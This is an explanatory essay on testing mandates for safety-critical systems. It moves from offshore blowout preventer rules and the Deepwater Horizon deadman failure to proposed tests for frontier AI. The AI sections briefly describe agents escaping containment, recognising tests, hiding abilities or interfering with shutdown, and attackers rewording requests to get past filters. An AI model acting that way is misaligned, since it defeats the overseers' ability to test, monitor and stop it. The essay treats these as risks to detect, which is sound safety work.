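# Designing testing requirements for safety-critical systems, before deployment and in service, and applying them to frontier AI

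## What a testing mandate contains

A testing mandate is a legal rule that requires someone to test a system at stated times and in a stated way, and to act on the result. Regulators impose such rules on nuclear reactors, drilling rigs, pipelines, vehicles, medical devices and other equipment whose failure can kill people or do lasting damage. Most of these rules require tests before the equipment enters service and for as long as it stays in use. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, is a recent candidate for similar rules, and most of the law on it dates from 2025 and 2026.

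### Why one approval is not enough

An authority approves a system for use based on evidence about the system at the time of the decision, and that evidence goes out of date. Equipment wears, and software can stop working properly because something around it changed, as when an update to a phone's operating system breaks an app that nobody has touched. A rarely used part can also fail without anyone noticing.

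A smoke alarm in a rented flat illustrates the main terms. The approval is the city's licence to let the flat, granted after checking that it has an alarm. Before the tenant moves in, the landlord presses the test button to check that the alarm sounds. This is a pre-deployment test, which someone must do before a system goes into use. The tenant then presses the button every month. This is an in-service test, which is repeated during use to show that the alarm would still work when needed. In March the battery dies. This is a latent failure, one that stays hidden until somebody tests the alarm or needs it. A kitchen fire in May is a demand, an occasion on which the safety function (here, waking the people in the flat) is needed. If the tenant skipped the April test, the dead battery may not be discovered until the alarm fails to sound during the fire.

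In-service tests matter most for equipment that stands idle until something goes wrong. A fridge doesn't need scheduled tests, because its owner finds out within a day if it breaks. Test coverage is the share of possible faults that a given test would reveal. On many smoke alarms, for example, the test button checks the battery and the horn but does not show whether smoke can reach the sensor. A monthly test with poor coverage can leave the same fault hidden for years.

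Nuclear plants have the same problem on a larger scale. A typical plant contains hundreds of valves with electric motors, many of which have to work under severe accident conditions. Power Magazine's *ASME Operation and Maintenance Inservice Testing Program Ensures Nuclear Component Operational Readiness* cites 2014 symposium proceedings on which parts of these valves failed most often over a five-year period. Electrical contacts came first with 80 failures, followed by contactors with 12. Valve discs and gears had 7 each. A valve with a failed contact can look sound until someone signals it to move.

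Plant operators test components for two purposes. Surveillance tests under the plant's technical specifications are meant to verify that a component works now and has worked since the previous test. Tests under the in-service testing code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) track wear, to give confidence that the component will keep working until the next test. A surveillance test can show that a component has worked since the previous test only if faults do not fix themselves, which is a fair assumption for a cracked part but a poor one for a loose wire. When a motor-operated valve is due for both maintenance and a test, the ASME code requires the test to come first, with the valve in its "as-found" condition, because maintenance could remove a fault that the test should have found.

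### One rule taken apart: the blowout preventer

A crew drilling a well may reach rock that holds oil and gas at high pressure. The crew keeps these fluids down with the weight of drilling mud, a dense liquid. If the mud is too light or drains away into the rock, the fluids push up the hole and can reach the rig and catch fire unless the crew closes the well. The crew closes it with a blowout preventer, a stack of valves and rams around the drill pipe, either on the rig or on the seabed. An annular preventer squeezes a rubber ring around whatever is in the hole. Pipe rams close around the pipe from both sides, and blind shear rams cut through the pipe and seal the hole. The crew can bleed off pressure or pump in heavier mud through side pipes called the choke and kill lines.

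In US federal waters, this equipment must be tested under section 250.737 of Title 30 of the Code of Federal Regulations (30 CFR 250.737). The regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), issued the section in 2016 as part of its response to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout and has amended it three times since. The version in force in August 2026 is eCFR's *What are the BOP system testing requirements?*, from the government's continuously updated online edition of the code. In July 2026 the Interior Department merged BSEE into a new Marine Minerals Administration, but according to Mondaq's *Establishment Of The Marine Minerals Administration*, the existing rules stay in force and BSEE keeps its operating authority during the transition.

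The first part of the rule defines what must be tested. The safety function comes from a neighbouring section, eCFR's *What are the general requirements for BOP systems and system components?*, which requires the system, with limited exceptions, to be capable "at all times" of closing and sealing the well against the highest pressure the operator expects at the surface, or at the seabed for a subsea stack. Section 250.737 includes the choke manifold and several valves on the drill string in the system, as well as the stack. Section 250.738, also in the eCFR, covers harder cases. An operator who adds spare components beyond the legal minimum must test them like the required ones, so that no one can claim extra protection from untested components. Pipe rams with no current use need no test until the operator intends to use them, provided that the permit application identifies them and the control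 panels label them clearly.

The mandate also specifies when tests are due. Some are due on set dates and others after retest triggers, which are events that require a new test no matter how recent the last one was.

| Occasion | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| Before a subsea preventer goes down to the well | Pressure test it at the surface, with water (the "stump test") |
| Within 30 days of the stump test | Begin the first test on the seabed, including the emergency system that closes the shear rams when the stack loses its link to the rig |
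| Every 7 days between pressure tests | Function test the annular preventers and pipe rams |
| Every 14 days | Pressure test the system; function test the shear rams |
| Every 30 days | Pressure test the blind shear rams |
| Before drilling out a new string of casing (the well's steel lining) | Pressure test, unless the stack stayed in place, the required pressures have not risen and the regular tests are up to date |
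| After disconnecting or repairing a pressure seal | Pressure test the affected components |
| After a shear ram has cut pipe | Bring the stack up, inspect it and run a full pressure test |

The eCFR text requires each test to begin before midnight on the fourteenth day after the previous test ends. A BSEE district manager can order more frequent tests if a blowout preventer performs badly. An operator with an approved plan for condition monitoring, which continuously measures the equipment's state, may test every 21 days instead. Whether 21 days should be the norm has long been disputed.

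A function test and a pressure test reveal different faults. In a function test, the crew operates the preventer to see whether it moves on command. In a pressure test, they close it and pump fluid against it to see whether it seals. Argonne National Laboratory's *Examination of Blowout Preventer Pressure Test Frequency* (2019), a study for BSEE with a notice that it does not represent agency policy, notes that the weekly function test cannot establish the condition of the rubber seals. A ram with a torn seal can close on time every week and still leak when the well kicks. The study also concluded that these seals fail mainly because of particular events and conditions in the well, and much less because of time alone. If so, fixed test intervals are not enough on their own, and the event-triggered tests in the table are also needed.

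Section 250.737 requires each component to undergo a low-pressure test, at 250 to 350 pounds per square inch (psi), and then a high-pressure test. If the initial pressure exceeds 500 psi, the crew must bleed it back to zero and begin again. The order matters because high pressure can force a rubber seal into place, and the seal may then hold at a low pressure that would otherwise have made it leak. For most rams, the high-pressure test must reach either the equipment's rated working pressure or, with BSEE's prior approval, 500 psi more than the highest pressure the operator expects in that well. A pipe ram rated for 15,000 psi on a well with an expected maximum of 9,000 psi would need a test at 15,000 psi, or at 9,500 psi with approval.

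Much of the finer detail is in Standard 53 of the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, rather than in section 250.737 itself. BSEE makes such documents binding by citing them in its regulations. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026), the latest rule to update these citations, explains that a cited standard has the force of law, but only in the edition cited. A newer edition is not binding until the government issues another rule. The regulator therefore doesn't have to write every procedure itself, but its rules lag behind whenever the industry revises its standard. Where the standard and section 250.737 conflict, operators must follow the section.

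The pass criterion is the stated result that separates a passed test from a failed one. Here, the component must hold the required pressure for 5 minutes, or for 3 minutes if it is surface equipment and a suitable chart or a digital recorder captures the test. If a chart is used, the test pressure must fall in the middle half of its range, which keeps the trace away from the edges of the scale. Two inspectors who look at the same trace should reach the same verdict, regardless of the crew's confidence in the result.

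An operator must give BSEE at least 72 hours' notice, so that an inspector can attend, before the first test of a surface preventer, the stump test and first seabed test of a subsea preventer, and any test that cuts pipe. If no inspector can witness the first test of a surface preventer or the stump test of a subsea preventer, the operator must submit the results within 72 hours of finishing the test. Section 250.737 does not require this notice for the routine 14-day test, so the regulator depends on the record for most tests in a preventer's working life.

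The eCFR sections on record-keeping require the daily report to give the order of the tests, the pressure and duration of each, and the control station that the crew used. Three people must sign the pressure charts as correct: the leaseholder's representative, the rig or contractor's representative, and the pump operator. The records stay on the rig during the operation and for 2 years afterwards. The signatures make a false entry harder, because several people would have to take part or someone would have to forge a signature.

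Testing protects people because the rules require action after a failure. The operator must correct the problem and retest the affected component. If the crew cannot resolve the problem promptly, operations stop until the district manager allows them to continue. If a control station does not work properly, operations stop immediately. Before repairing or replacing part of the blowout preventer, the operator must put the well into a safe condition. Afterwards, an independent third party must document the work and certify that the preventer's earlier certification remains valid, and drilling resumes only with BSEE's approval. An operator fighting a well-control problem may postpone a test, but must record the reason and run the test after the next time the drill string comes out of the hole.

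Equipment that fails on one rig may also fail on another. Under the general requirements in the eCFR, the operator must therefore notify both BSEE and the manufacturer within 30 days of discovering a failure, start an investigation within 90 days of the failure, and finish it within a further 120 days. BSEE proposed in the Federal Register (2026) to allow 120 days to start the investigation, but the text in force in August 2026 still allowed 90.

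The drafter of a mandate for another technology has to settle the same matters in order. The drafter first chooses the function under test, because the pass criterion depends on it. The criterion comes next, since a test interval means little until it is clear what a pass would show. The drafter can then set the tests before use, the events that trigger a retest, and the routine interval. Only then can the drafter see how often testing will halt production, whether the tests create dangers of their own, and who is fit to run them. Section 250.737 sets no penalties and no date for reviewing the rule, so the drafter has to provide for these elsewhere.

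### What differs for frontier AI

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. A copy run in ten years will contain the same numbers as today, so wear, one of the classic reasons for in-service tests, does not apply.

The other reasons become stronger, because nearly everything around the weights keeps changing. Developers rewrite the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. They connect it to new tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and they adjust the safeguards, meaning the filters, monitors and access limits that restrict what a deployed model does or who can use it. New users use the model for new purposes, and people who want to misuse it learn how. Unlike a rubber seal, a filter against dangerous requests can become useless in an afternoon because a stranger has published a way around it, even if the developer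 has changed none of its code.

Unlike a blowout preventer, an AI filter also faces people who search for its weak points. A person who wants help with a weapon can try one wording after another until the filter misses one, and then share that wording. A filter that blocks 99 of 100 test requests may therefore offer much less than 99 percent protection against someone patient. The five-minute pressure test used on preventers has no obvious counterpart for these filters.

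Specifying what is under test also takes more care, because "testing an AI" can mean testing the model, the deployed system or the organisation that runs it. A good result for one is weak evidence about the others.

Tests of the model measure what the weights make possible. They are usually capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a weapon. Testers often switch off safeguards for these evaluations because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. Results can go out of date even if the weights don't change, because better prompts and tools may draw out abilities that earlier testers missed. New weights and new techniques for drawing out a model's abilities are therefore both reasons to retest.

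The deployed system is the model together with its instructions, tools, filters, monitors and access limits. It most resembles the blowout preventer, because it contains most of the safety functions. Suppose a developer tests a chat assistant in March and in June lets the same model send emails and run code. The weights are identical, and the capability evaluation may still hold if the testers gave the model similar tools. But the March test of the assistant as a system no longer applies, because the system has changed. If an engineer disabled a filter during maintenance and forgot to switch it back on, that would be a clear example of a latent failure, and a test of the model alone could not reveal it.

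A testing mandate also covers the developer's organisation, including the staff who read alerts, the manager with authority to shut a model down at night, and the procedure for telling a regulator. A monitor can correctly flag a dangerous user but send the alert to an inbox that nobody has opened since a reorganisation. Drills can find such faults, and so can an audit, in which an outsider checks whether a company did what its rules, plans and test records say. Offshore drilling law already regulates organisations in some places. It requires training for the people who maintain and repair blowout preventers, as the eCFR sets out, and normally requires a certified quality management system at the factory that builds them. Organisational tests matter more for an AI developer, because a shutdown or a report to the authorities may depend on a handful of people, and those people change jobs far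 more often than a preventer's steel rams are replaced.

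## Decide which functions must be tested

Routine tests tend to cover the parts of a system that people use every day, but an accident may require a part that is otherwise never used. The blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, had this problem. The well blew out on April 20, 2010, killing 11 people and injuring 17. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, traces the preventer's failure part by part in *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014).

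### An emergency system that nobody had to test

The crew normally operated the preventer from panels on the rig. Pressing a button sent a signal down a cable to two control units on the seabed, the blue pod and the yellow pod. Valves in the pods then let hydraulic fluid through to close the rams. The rig supplied the electricity and the fluid.

If an explosion broke those links, an automatic system called the deadman had to close the blind shear ram, which cuts the pipe and seals the well. The deadman would act once the pods had lost power and communication from the rig, contact with each other, and hydraulic pressure. It ran on batteries and on fluid stored under pressure on the preventer itself. Each pod held two computers, and any one of the four should have been able to complete the sequence.

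The crew tested the blind shear ram every week by closing it. The ram had two hydraulic circuits, each with its own valves. One operated at about 1,500 psi for closing on an empty hole, and the other at about 4,000 psi for cutting pipe. The weekly test used the low-pressure circuit, but the deadman depended on the high-pressure one. The test complied with the rules because US regulations cited industry guidance that called for weekly operation of all "operational components", and companies commonly took a component to mean a ram or an annular preventer, so closing the ram by either circuit counted.

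Neither regulation nor industry practice required a test of the deadman. *Deepwater Horizon RBS 8D BOP MUX Control System Report* (2014), which the consultancy Engineering Services wrote for the Chemical Safety Board, found no evidence that anyone had tested the deadman before the preventer went down to Macondo or while it was there. A 2003 study for the offshore regulator of the time had already warned that if a deadman's sensors, batteries or electronics failed, the first sign would be that it did not work when needed.

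Both pods had wiring faults. In the blue pod, missing or disconnected wires falsely indicated that the rig's power and communication had failed. The pod switched to its 27-volt emergency battery to monitor for a loss of hydraulic pressure, and drained the battery before the accident. The yellow pod's fault was in the valve for the high-pressure circuit. Either of the valve's two coils could open it alone, but one was wired backwards. With both coils on, their magnetic fields cancelled out and the valve stayed shut.

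The yellow pod also had a run-down 9-volt battery, which probably left one of the two coils without a command. The other coil then had nothing opposing it and opened the valve. So the deadman probably did fire on the night of the accident, because one fault in the yellow pod happened to cancel another.

### Why the well stayed open

At about 9:43 p.m., with oil and gas already rising towards the rig, the crew closed an annular preventer. It did not seal, probably because the flow had eroded its rubber. About four minutes later they closed at least one pipe ram, which sealed the well. Gas that had already passed the preventer kept rising, and the first explosions followed at about 9:49.

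According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, closing the pipe ram probably also bent the drill pipe. Pressure rose inside the pipe and fell outside it, above the closed ram. No pipe is perfectly straight, and the outer side of any slight curve has more surface for the inner pressure to push on. A large enough pressure difference therefore makes the pipe buckle. When the deadman fired, the pipe lay off-centre and partly outside the shear ram's blades. The shear ram squeezed and punctured the pipe but stopped before closing fully, and oil began to flow again from the well, which the crew had sealed minutes earlier.

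A better test would have found the wiring faults, but on this account it would probably not have prevented the blowout, because the ram received the command to close and could not carry it out. Other investigators explained the bent pipe differently and disagreed about whether the deadman worked that night. The ram may have closed only on April 22, when a robot triggered a separate emergency function. The board had test results that most of the earlier investigators lacked, but it does not rule out every rival explanation. If the ram first closed on April 22, the wiring faults may have deprived the crew of a chance to close the well on the first night.

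The deadman had another weakness that no wiring test could have found. For most of the drilling at Macondo, the crew used pipe 6⅝ inches across, which the blind shear ram could not cut according to the manufacturer's latest data. At least one senior supervisor knew this. Transocean, which operated the rig, had a workaround, which was to cut the pipe with a stronger ram that could not seal and then close the blind shear ram on the empty hole, but nobody had programmed the deadman to do this. The pipe in the preventer on April 20 was smaller, but for much of the job the deadman could not have been relied on to seal the well, even if it had been wired perfectly.

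### What the rule now requires of the deadman

US rules now require operators to test the deadman each time they install a subsea preventer, once at the surface during the stump test and again during the first test on the seabed. Under section 250.737 in the eCFR, the seabed test must include closing the shearing rams. To confirm that the blind shear ram has closed, the operator holds 1,000 psi against it for 5 minutes. The operator also records the pressure remaining in the stored fluid. The district manager must approve the procedure in advance, and it must include diagrams of the actual circuits that would operate in an emergency.

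The section sets no date for repeating the test, although the district manager may order a repeat. Operators must also follow the American Petroleum Institute's Standard 53, whose fourth edition called for a seabed deadman test only at commissioning or within five years of the previous one. In June 2026 BSEE adopted the fifth edition, from 2018, in a rule that took effect on August 10 (BSEE, 2026).

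The fifth edition does not appear to require a repeat either. Murchison Drilling Schools' *API STD 53, Fifth Edition*, a training company's copy of the test tables, lists a deadman test before deployment and another when the preventer first latches onto the well. The tables for later tests include only some of the deadman's parts. Crews must test the high-pressure shear circuits at least every 90 days and the emergency fluid supply at least every 180 days. A preventer that stays on one well for a year could therefore go that long without a full deadman test. The changes BSEE proposed in the Federal Register in February 2026 would not affect these tests.

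The 90-day test is an improvement because it uses the circuit that contained the reversed coil. But crews test through one pod at a time and alternate, so a given pod may go 180 days between tests. The test may also miss a flat deadman battery, since on a design like the Deepwater Horizon's the rig supplies the power during normal operation. It might even miss the reversed coil. Another valve in the yellow pod had the same fault and was in regular use, yet the daily drilling reports recorded no trouble with the function it controlled. Engineering Services suggests that operators could have made that function work by pressing the button repeatedly.

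A deadman test of the whole preventer has a different weakness. If one of the four computers can close the ram, the test can pass with the other three broken. After the accident, investigators ran the deadman sequence three times on the recovered yellow pod with the reversed coil in place. The ram closed every time, so an inspector who checked only for closure would have recorded three passes. The first closure came late, probably because the valve stayed shut until the weak battery died.

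In 2014 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute to add checks on the individual redundant systems, separate from the test of the whole. In January 2021 the Board accepted the fifth edition as sufficient, citing the deadman test at first latch-up and the 90-day circuit test, according to its *Recommendations Status Change Summary*. That decision seems generous, because neither the federal rule nor the copied tables expressly require the crew to run the deadman from each computer separately.

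The manufacturer, Cameron, already had such a procedure at its factory. Testers took one computer at a time, cut its power and communication, and waited 30 seconds to confirm that nothing happened. They then cut the hydraulic pressure, and the deadman had to start within 15 seconds. They then repeated the test in the opposite order. The blue pod would have failed at the first step, because its wiring faults would have set off the deadman too early. But the Deepwater Horizon's control system did not allow the crew to test the four computers separately, either on the rig or on the seabed. A drafter who wants separate tests may therefore have to require equipment that allows them, and do so before it is built.

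Backup parts need testing together as well as separately. Separate tests alone would have missed the reversed coil, because the valve opens normally when only one computer operates it and jams only when both do. Cameron and Transocean both had written instructions for testing a rebuilt valve with both coils on, but investigators found no record that anyone had done this with the faulty one.

### From accidents to functions to faults

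The drafter should start with the accidents that the mandate is meant to prevent. British, Norwegian and Australian offshore rules define major accidents and require companies to plan specifically for them. The US offshore safety regulator had no such definition when the U.S. Chemical Safety Board compared the systems in 2014. The definition matters because companies deal with minor injuries and breakdowns all the time, while a blowout is rare enough to be overlooked. A few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, outside inspectors recommended fresh paint, corrosion treatment and replacement valve handles for the rig. They also recommended recertifying the annular preventers, but their inspection was a general check of the rig's condition and was not designed to show that the safeguards against a blowout would work.

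For each accident, the drafter then lists what has to work to prevent it or limit the harm. British rules call something a "safety critical element" if its failure could cause or contribute to a major accident, or if its purpose is to prevent or limit one. The list can also include people's actions, because a pipe ram is of little use if nobody notices that oil is entering the well.

It helps to describe each function together with the accident conditions in which it must work. A crew can satisfy "Close the blind shear ram" on a calm morning with full power. "Cut the pipe in use and seal the well after an explosion has cut the rig's power, communication and hydraulic supply" requires a different test. The description can follow guidance from the Energy Institute, a British professional body, and state what the element must do, for how long, how likely it is to work on demand, what it must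 survive, and which other systems it depends on. For the deadman, those systems include the batteries.

Then comes the comparison of possible faults with available tests. Transocean had got as far as the list of functions. In 2003 it assessed the major accidents that could happen on the rig, including a blowout, and counted the preventer's redundant controls among the safeguards. It did not follow this with tests that could show whether each control worked. For the faults and limits discussed above, the comparison would have looked like this:

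| Problem on the Deepwater Horizon | Weekly closing of the ram | Deadman test of the whole preventer | Check that would find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue pod: faulty wiring and flat 27-volt battery | Misses it; the rig supplies the power | Misses it if the yellow pod works | Run the deadman from each blue computer alone |
| Yellow pod: reversed coil | Misses it; the test uses a different valve | Misses it if the blue pod works, or if only one coil has power | Switch on both coils of that valve together |
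| Yellow pod: flat 9-volt battery | Misses it | Misses it if another computer works | Run the deadman from that computer alone |
| Pipe too large for the ram | Misses it; the hole is empty | Misses it if the hole is empty | Compare each pipe size with the manufacturer's cutting data |
| Pipe bent off-centre | Misses it | Misses it | No routine test; the design or the crew's procedures must deal with it |

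The last two rows show the limits of testing. Cutting pipe can damage a ram's blades, so crews do not regularly test the ram this way, and operators rely on factory tests and the manufacturer's data instead. Where a function can't be fully tested, the mandate should allow use only under conditions supported by evidence, for example by banning pipe that the ram cannot reliably cut.

The way a test triggers a function also affects which faults it can find. Before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, technicians tested a high-level alarm on a drum by pushing its float up with a metal rod. The alarm sounded, but the float had a defect that probably stopped it from responding properly to rising liquid, and pushing it with a rod didn't reveal this. The manufacturer recommended raising the liquid level instead, which would have tested the float as well as the alarm.

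### The functions of a frontier model

The same method works for frontier AI, although the accidents are less familiar. A user might get practical help with a biological weapon, so the system needs refusals, filters and monitoring. A thief might copy the weights, so it needs security. An agent, meaning a model that carries out long tasks with tools and little supervision, might get out of its test environment and attack other computers, so it needs containment, monitoring and a way to shut the agent down. The company already needs security and containment during internal deployment, when it uses a model it has not released.

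The table lists six things to test. The first, dangerous capability, is a hazard and not a safety function, but it belongs here because it determines how much the safeguards have to withstand. Similarly, the expected pressure in a well determines how much pressure a blowout preventer has to withstand in its test.

| What to test | Available test | What a good result shows | What it leaves unseen |
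|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Specialists set the model tasks from weapons work or hacking, with safeguards off | The model failed these tasks with the prompts, tools and time that the testers gave it | What better tools or more attempts would achieve; abilities that the model hid or the tasks did not cover |
| Refusal and filtering | Hired attackers try to obtain forbidden answers, from each layer alone and then from the whole system | These attackers did not get through in the time they had | New ways around the filter; languages and file types that nobody tried |
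| Misuse monitoring | Testers open ordinary accounts and imitate a misuser, without warning the reviewers | The monitor caught this pattern and someone acted on the alert | Patterns that nobody imitated; misuse spread over many accounts; performance when alerts pile up |
| Security of weights | Hired intruders try to copy a harmless decoy file stored in the same way as the weights | These intruders found no way in under the agreed rules | Better-funded attackers; bribed staff; someone who is already inside |
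| Containment of agents | Testers give an agent a task that tempts it to leave a closed environment, and try known escape routes themselves | The barriers and alarms handled these attempts | Unknown escape routes; differences between the test environment and the real one; an agent that recognises the test |
| Shutdown | Night staff stop every copy in a drill, using the emergency route with the normal controls switched off | The staff had the authority and the means to stop the copies on the company's list | Copies missing from the list, including stolen ones; an agent that interferes with the shutdown |

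Layered safeguards can hide one another's faults, as the two pods did. Suppose a developer relies on the model's own refusals, a filter on requests and a filter on answers. If testers send 500 dangerous requests and the system blocks them all, the request filter may have blocked every one while the answer filter was switched off. Nobody would find out until an attacker got past the request filter. Testing each layer with the others disabled would reveal the fault, provided the developer has built the system to allow it.

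Layers can also pass their own tests but fail when combined. For example, the incoming filter might discard the messages it blocks, while the monitor looks for suspicious users in the record of conversations. Someone could then make a thousand blocked attempts without triggering an alert, because the monitor would never receive them.

Tests of monitoring can miss a failure like that of the Texas City alarm. A manager could insert a made-up alert into the reviewers' queue and time their response, but that would test only the reviewers, not whether the monitor would have produced the alert. A better test sends realistic requests from a real account and ends when someone blocks the account.

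Developers are most likely to repeat the Macondo mistake with shutdown. Engineers stop and restart copies of a model all the time, so a developer may believe that it tests shutdown every day. But those routine stops use the normal control software, with the usual staff at their desks. In an emergency, an intruder or an AI agent may have disabled that software, and the only person awake may not know whether they are allowed to take the product offline. An obligation to "test shutdown procedures" would let the company count routine restarts, so the mandate should name the emergency route and the conditions under which it has to work.

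Refusals and filters are different because users trigger them constantly, but this doesn't reduce the need for scheduled tests. A user who gets a forbidden answer has no reason to report it, so a hole in a filter can remain a latent failure even in a product that millions of people use every day.

Some accidents will defeat a function that works perfectly, as the bent pipe may have done. A shutdown command cannot reach a stolen copy on a thief's computer, even if the developer passes every drill. The developer has to prevent that accident by securing the weights, and the mandate should not count shutdown as a safeguard against it.

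The drafter also has to decide whether to fix the list in law or let each developer write its own. In Britain, Norway and Australia, offshore companies identify their own critical elements and independent specialists check them. This suits a technology that changes quickly, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board warns that such schemes can turn into paperwork. A list fixed in law is easier to enforce, but it may omit a critical function, and a company could then comply without testing that function. For frontier AI, the law could name the accidents and a minimum set of functions, such as the six in the table, and require each developer to add any others its own systems need. The developer should also have to state, for every function, which faults its tests cannot reveal, so that an outside reviewer can challenge those gaps before an accident happens.

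## State what counts as a pass

After choosing a function and a way to test it, the drafter has to state which result passes. For a blowout preventer, the drafter needs to write little more than that the component must hold the required pressure for five minutes. No single reading can determine whether a chatbot's filter or the software that flies an airliner passes. Regulators can set a measurable limit, prescribe a process for the developer to follow, or ask for a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the system is safe enough.

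### A limit, a process or an argument

A measured limit shows most clearly whether a system has passed, but strictly it covers only the conditions tested. Engineers can often apply the result to other conditions because physical equipment tends to respond smoothly as conditions change. A steel housing that withstands 15,000 psi will also withstand 9,000. A rubber seal that holds at high pressure may still leak at low pressure, which is why the preventer rule adds a low-pressure test.

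Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than because an identifiable stress grows too large. A tester therefore can't overload a program and conclude that it will cope with milder conditions. For example, a chatbot that refuses a blunt request for a nerve agent recipe may still provide one when the request looks harmless.

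Aviation regulators rely heavily on process instead. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C (2011), sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft. Level E has no objectives. For the most critical software, the developer must meet 71 (Rushby, 2015, *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*). Some of these concern the software's written requirements, which must include everything the aircraft's designers asked for and nothing else. The standard is optional in the US. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognizes it as one acceptable way to satisfy the airworthiness rules, but a company that chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects.

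A pass under DO-178C establishes that the developer did the listed work and has the records to prove it, but it does not establish the software's failure rate or that its requirements were right. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a study for the FAA, shows that the standard assumes a separate process has already assessed the aircraft's safety and set the requirements. As of 2015, Rushby knew of no serious airliner incident that investigators had traced to faulty software, but they had traced some to faulty requirements. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, fit the same pattern, because the software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to wrong readings from one sensor, much as its designers had specified.

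The good record is also hard to credit to the standard itself, since pilots, maintenance and cautious design contribute too. In the NASA paper *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway concede that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work. Even a perfect record proves less than it seems to. If we knew nothing about a method beforehand and it has succeeded on all n products so far, Littlewood and Strigini put its chance of succeeding on the next one at (n+1)/(n+2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance of failure on the next product is still one in twelve, assuming it resembles the earlier ones. A process rule for frontier AI would start with a much shorter record than aviation's and would cover products that change a great deal from one generation to the next.

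In a safety case, the developer chooses the evidence but has to explain why it is sufficient. The document starts from a claim, such as "this model will not give a novice useful help with a biological weapon", and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on a test result or another observation. Safety cases suit new technology because the developer can use methods that no standard yet lists. They also reveal assumptions that a checklist leaves unstated.

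However, a safety case passes when a reviewer finds it convincing, and reviewers make mistakes. Rushby worries most about confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. A case written for a single system also gets less scrutiny than a shared standard, which many experts argue over for years. Perhaps only the developer and one regulator read the case. He recommends using templates that a whole field has examined and having reviewers deliberately look for reasons each step might fail.

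A rule that requires only "a safety case" has no pass criterion. Holloway and Graydon drop the words "compelling, comprehensible and valid" from a common definition of the term, because a document can be a safety case and still be a bad one. The drafter must therefore specify who judges the case, which claims it must support, and what happens if the judge is not persuaded. For frontier AI, a sensible rule would use all three kinds of criterion: limits for whatever testers can measure, a prescribed process for running the tests, and a safety case explaining why the results are enough for the planned use.

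### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers send a filter 3,000 dangerous requests and it blocks every one. The true failure rate could be zero, or it could be low enough that the testers saw no failures by luck.

If the filter fails on a share p of requests, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p, which gives a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n when n is large. After 3,000 trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1 percent, which would produce 10,000 failures over 10 million uses.

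| Clean runs | Failure rate still possible, at 95 percent confidence | Failures at that rate in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

These figures hold only if the trials are independent and representative. If testers write 30 questions and reword each one 100 times, they have closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000. They still need to vary the wording, because it can change a model's response. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small changes of phrasing switched leading language models between refusing and complying in 5 to 20 percent of cases.

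The 3/n bound applies to requests drawn at random from some population, so it does not cover an attacker who searches for the filter's weak points. The drafter can set a failure rate for ordinary users, but the criterion for attackers should state how much effort the filter must withstand. For example, the rule could require that a team with specified skills, tools and hours find no method that reliably gets past the filter across a set of forbidden questions.

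The rule also has to keep a developer from repeating a test until it passes. A filter with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. A developer that runs the whole series 14 times has about an even chance of getting at least one clean run, and could submit only that one. The rule should require the developer to register each series before it starts and to report all of them. If the developer repairs a fault, it needs new test requests, because the filter has been adjusted to block the old ones. The repair may also have created a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time and find no failure caused by the repair.

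A zero-failure criterion can also fail good systems. A filter that fails on one request in 10,000 has a tenth of the failure rate that the 0.1 percent limit allows, but it would still fail the 3,000-run test about a quarter of the time. The drafter can reduce this risk by allowing a few failures in a larger number of trials, but must fix both numbers before anyone sees a result.

### Why testing cannot show the lowest failure rates

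For some functions, a failure rate of one in a thousand is far too high. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a system would have about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

No one can show such a low failure rate by testing alone. By one calculation, if an observer starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for some period without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for at least as long again. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. A shorter test can support the claim only if the observer already had strong grounds to believe it.

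Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion using a different method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993. They calculated how long testers would have to wait to see one failure in a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The wait would be over a million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once, and one failure would still give a very uncertain estimate of the failure rate.

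Finding and fixing faults during testing does not close the gap, because the faults that cause frequent failures are removed first, and the rest take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a military-style command and control system. The estimated time between failures was 3.7 times as long at the 130th failure as at the 40th, but reaching the 130th took almost 12 times as much testing. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

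Backup layers help less than multiplying their miss rates suggests. If a developer has three filters that each miss 1 percent of dangerous requests, all three will miss only one in a million if they fail independently. Experiments with programs written by separate teams found smaller gains than independence would give, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. A request in a rare language may defeat all three filters for the same reason. The rule should therefore accept a combined figure only from a test of the combined system.

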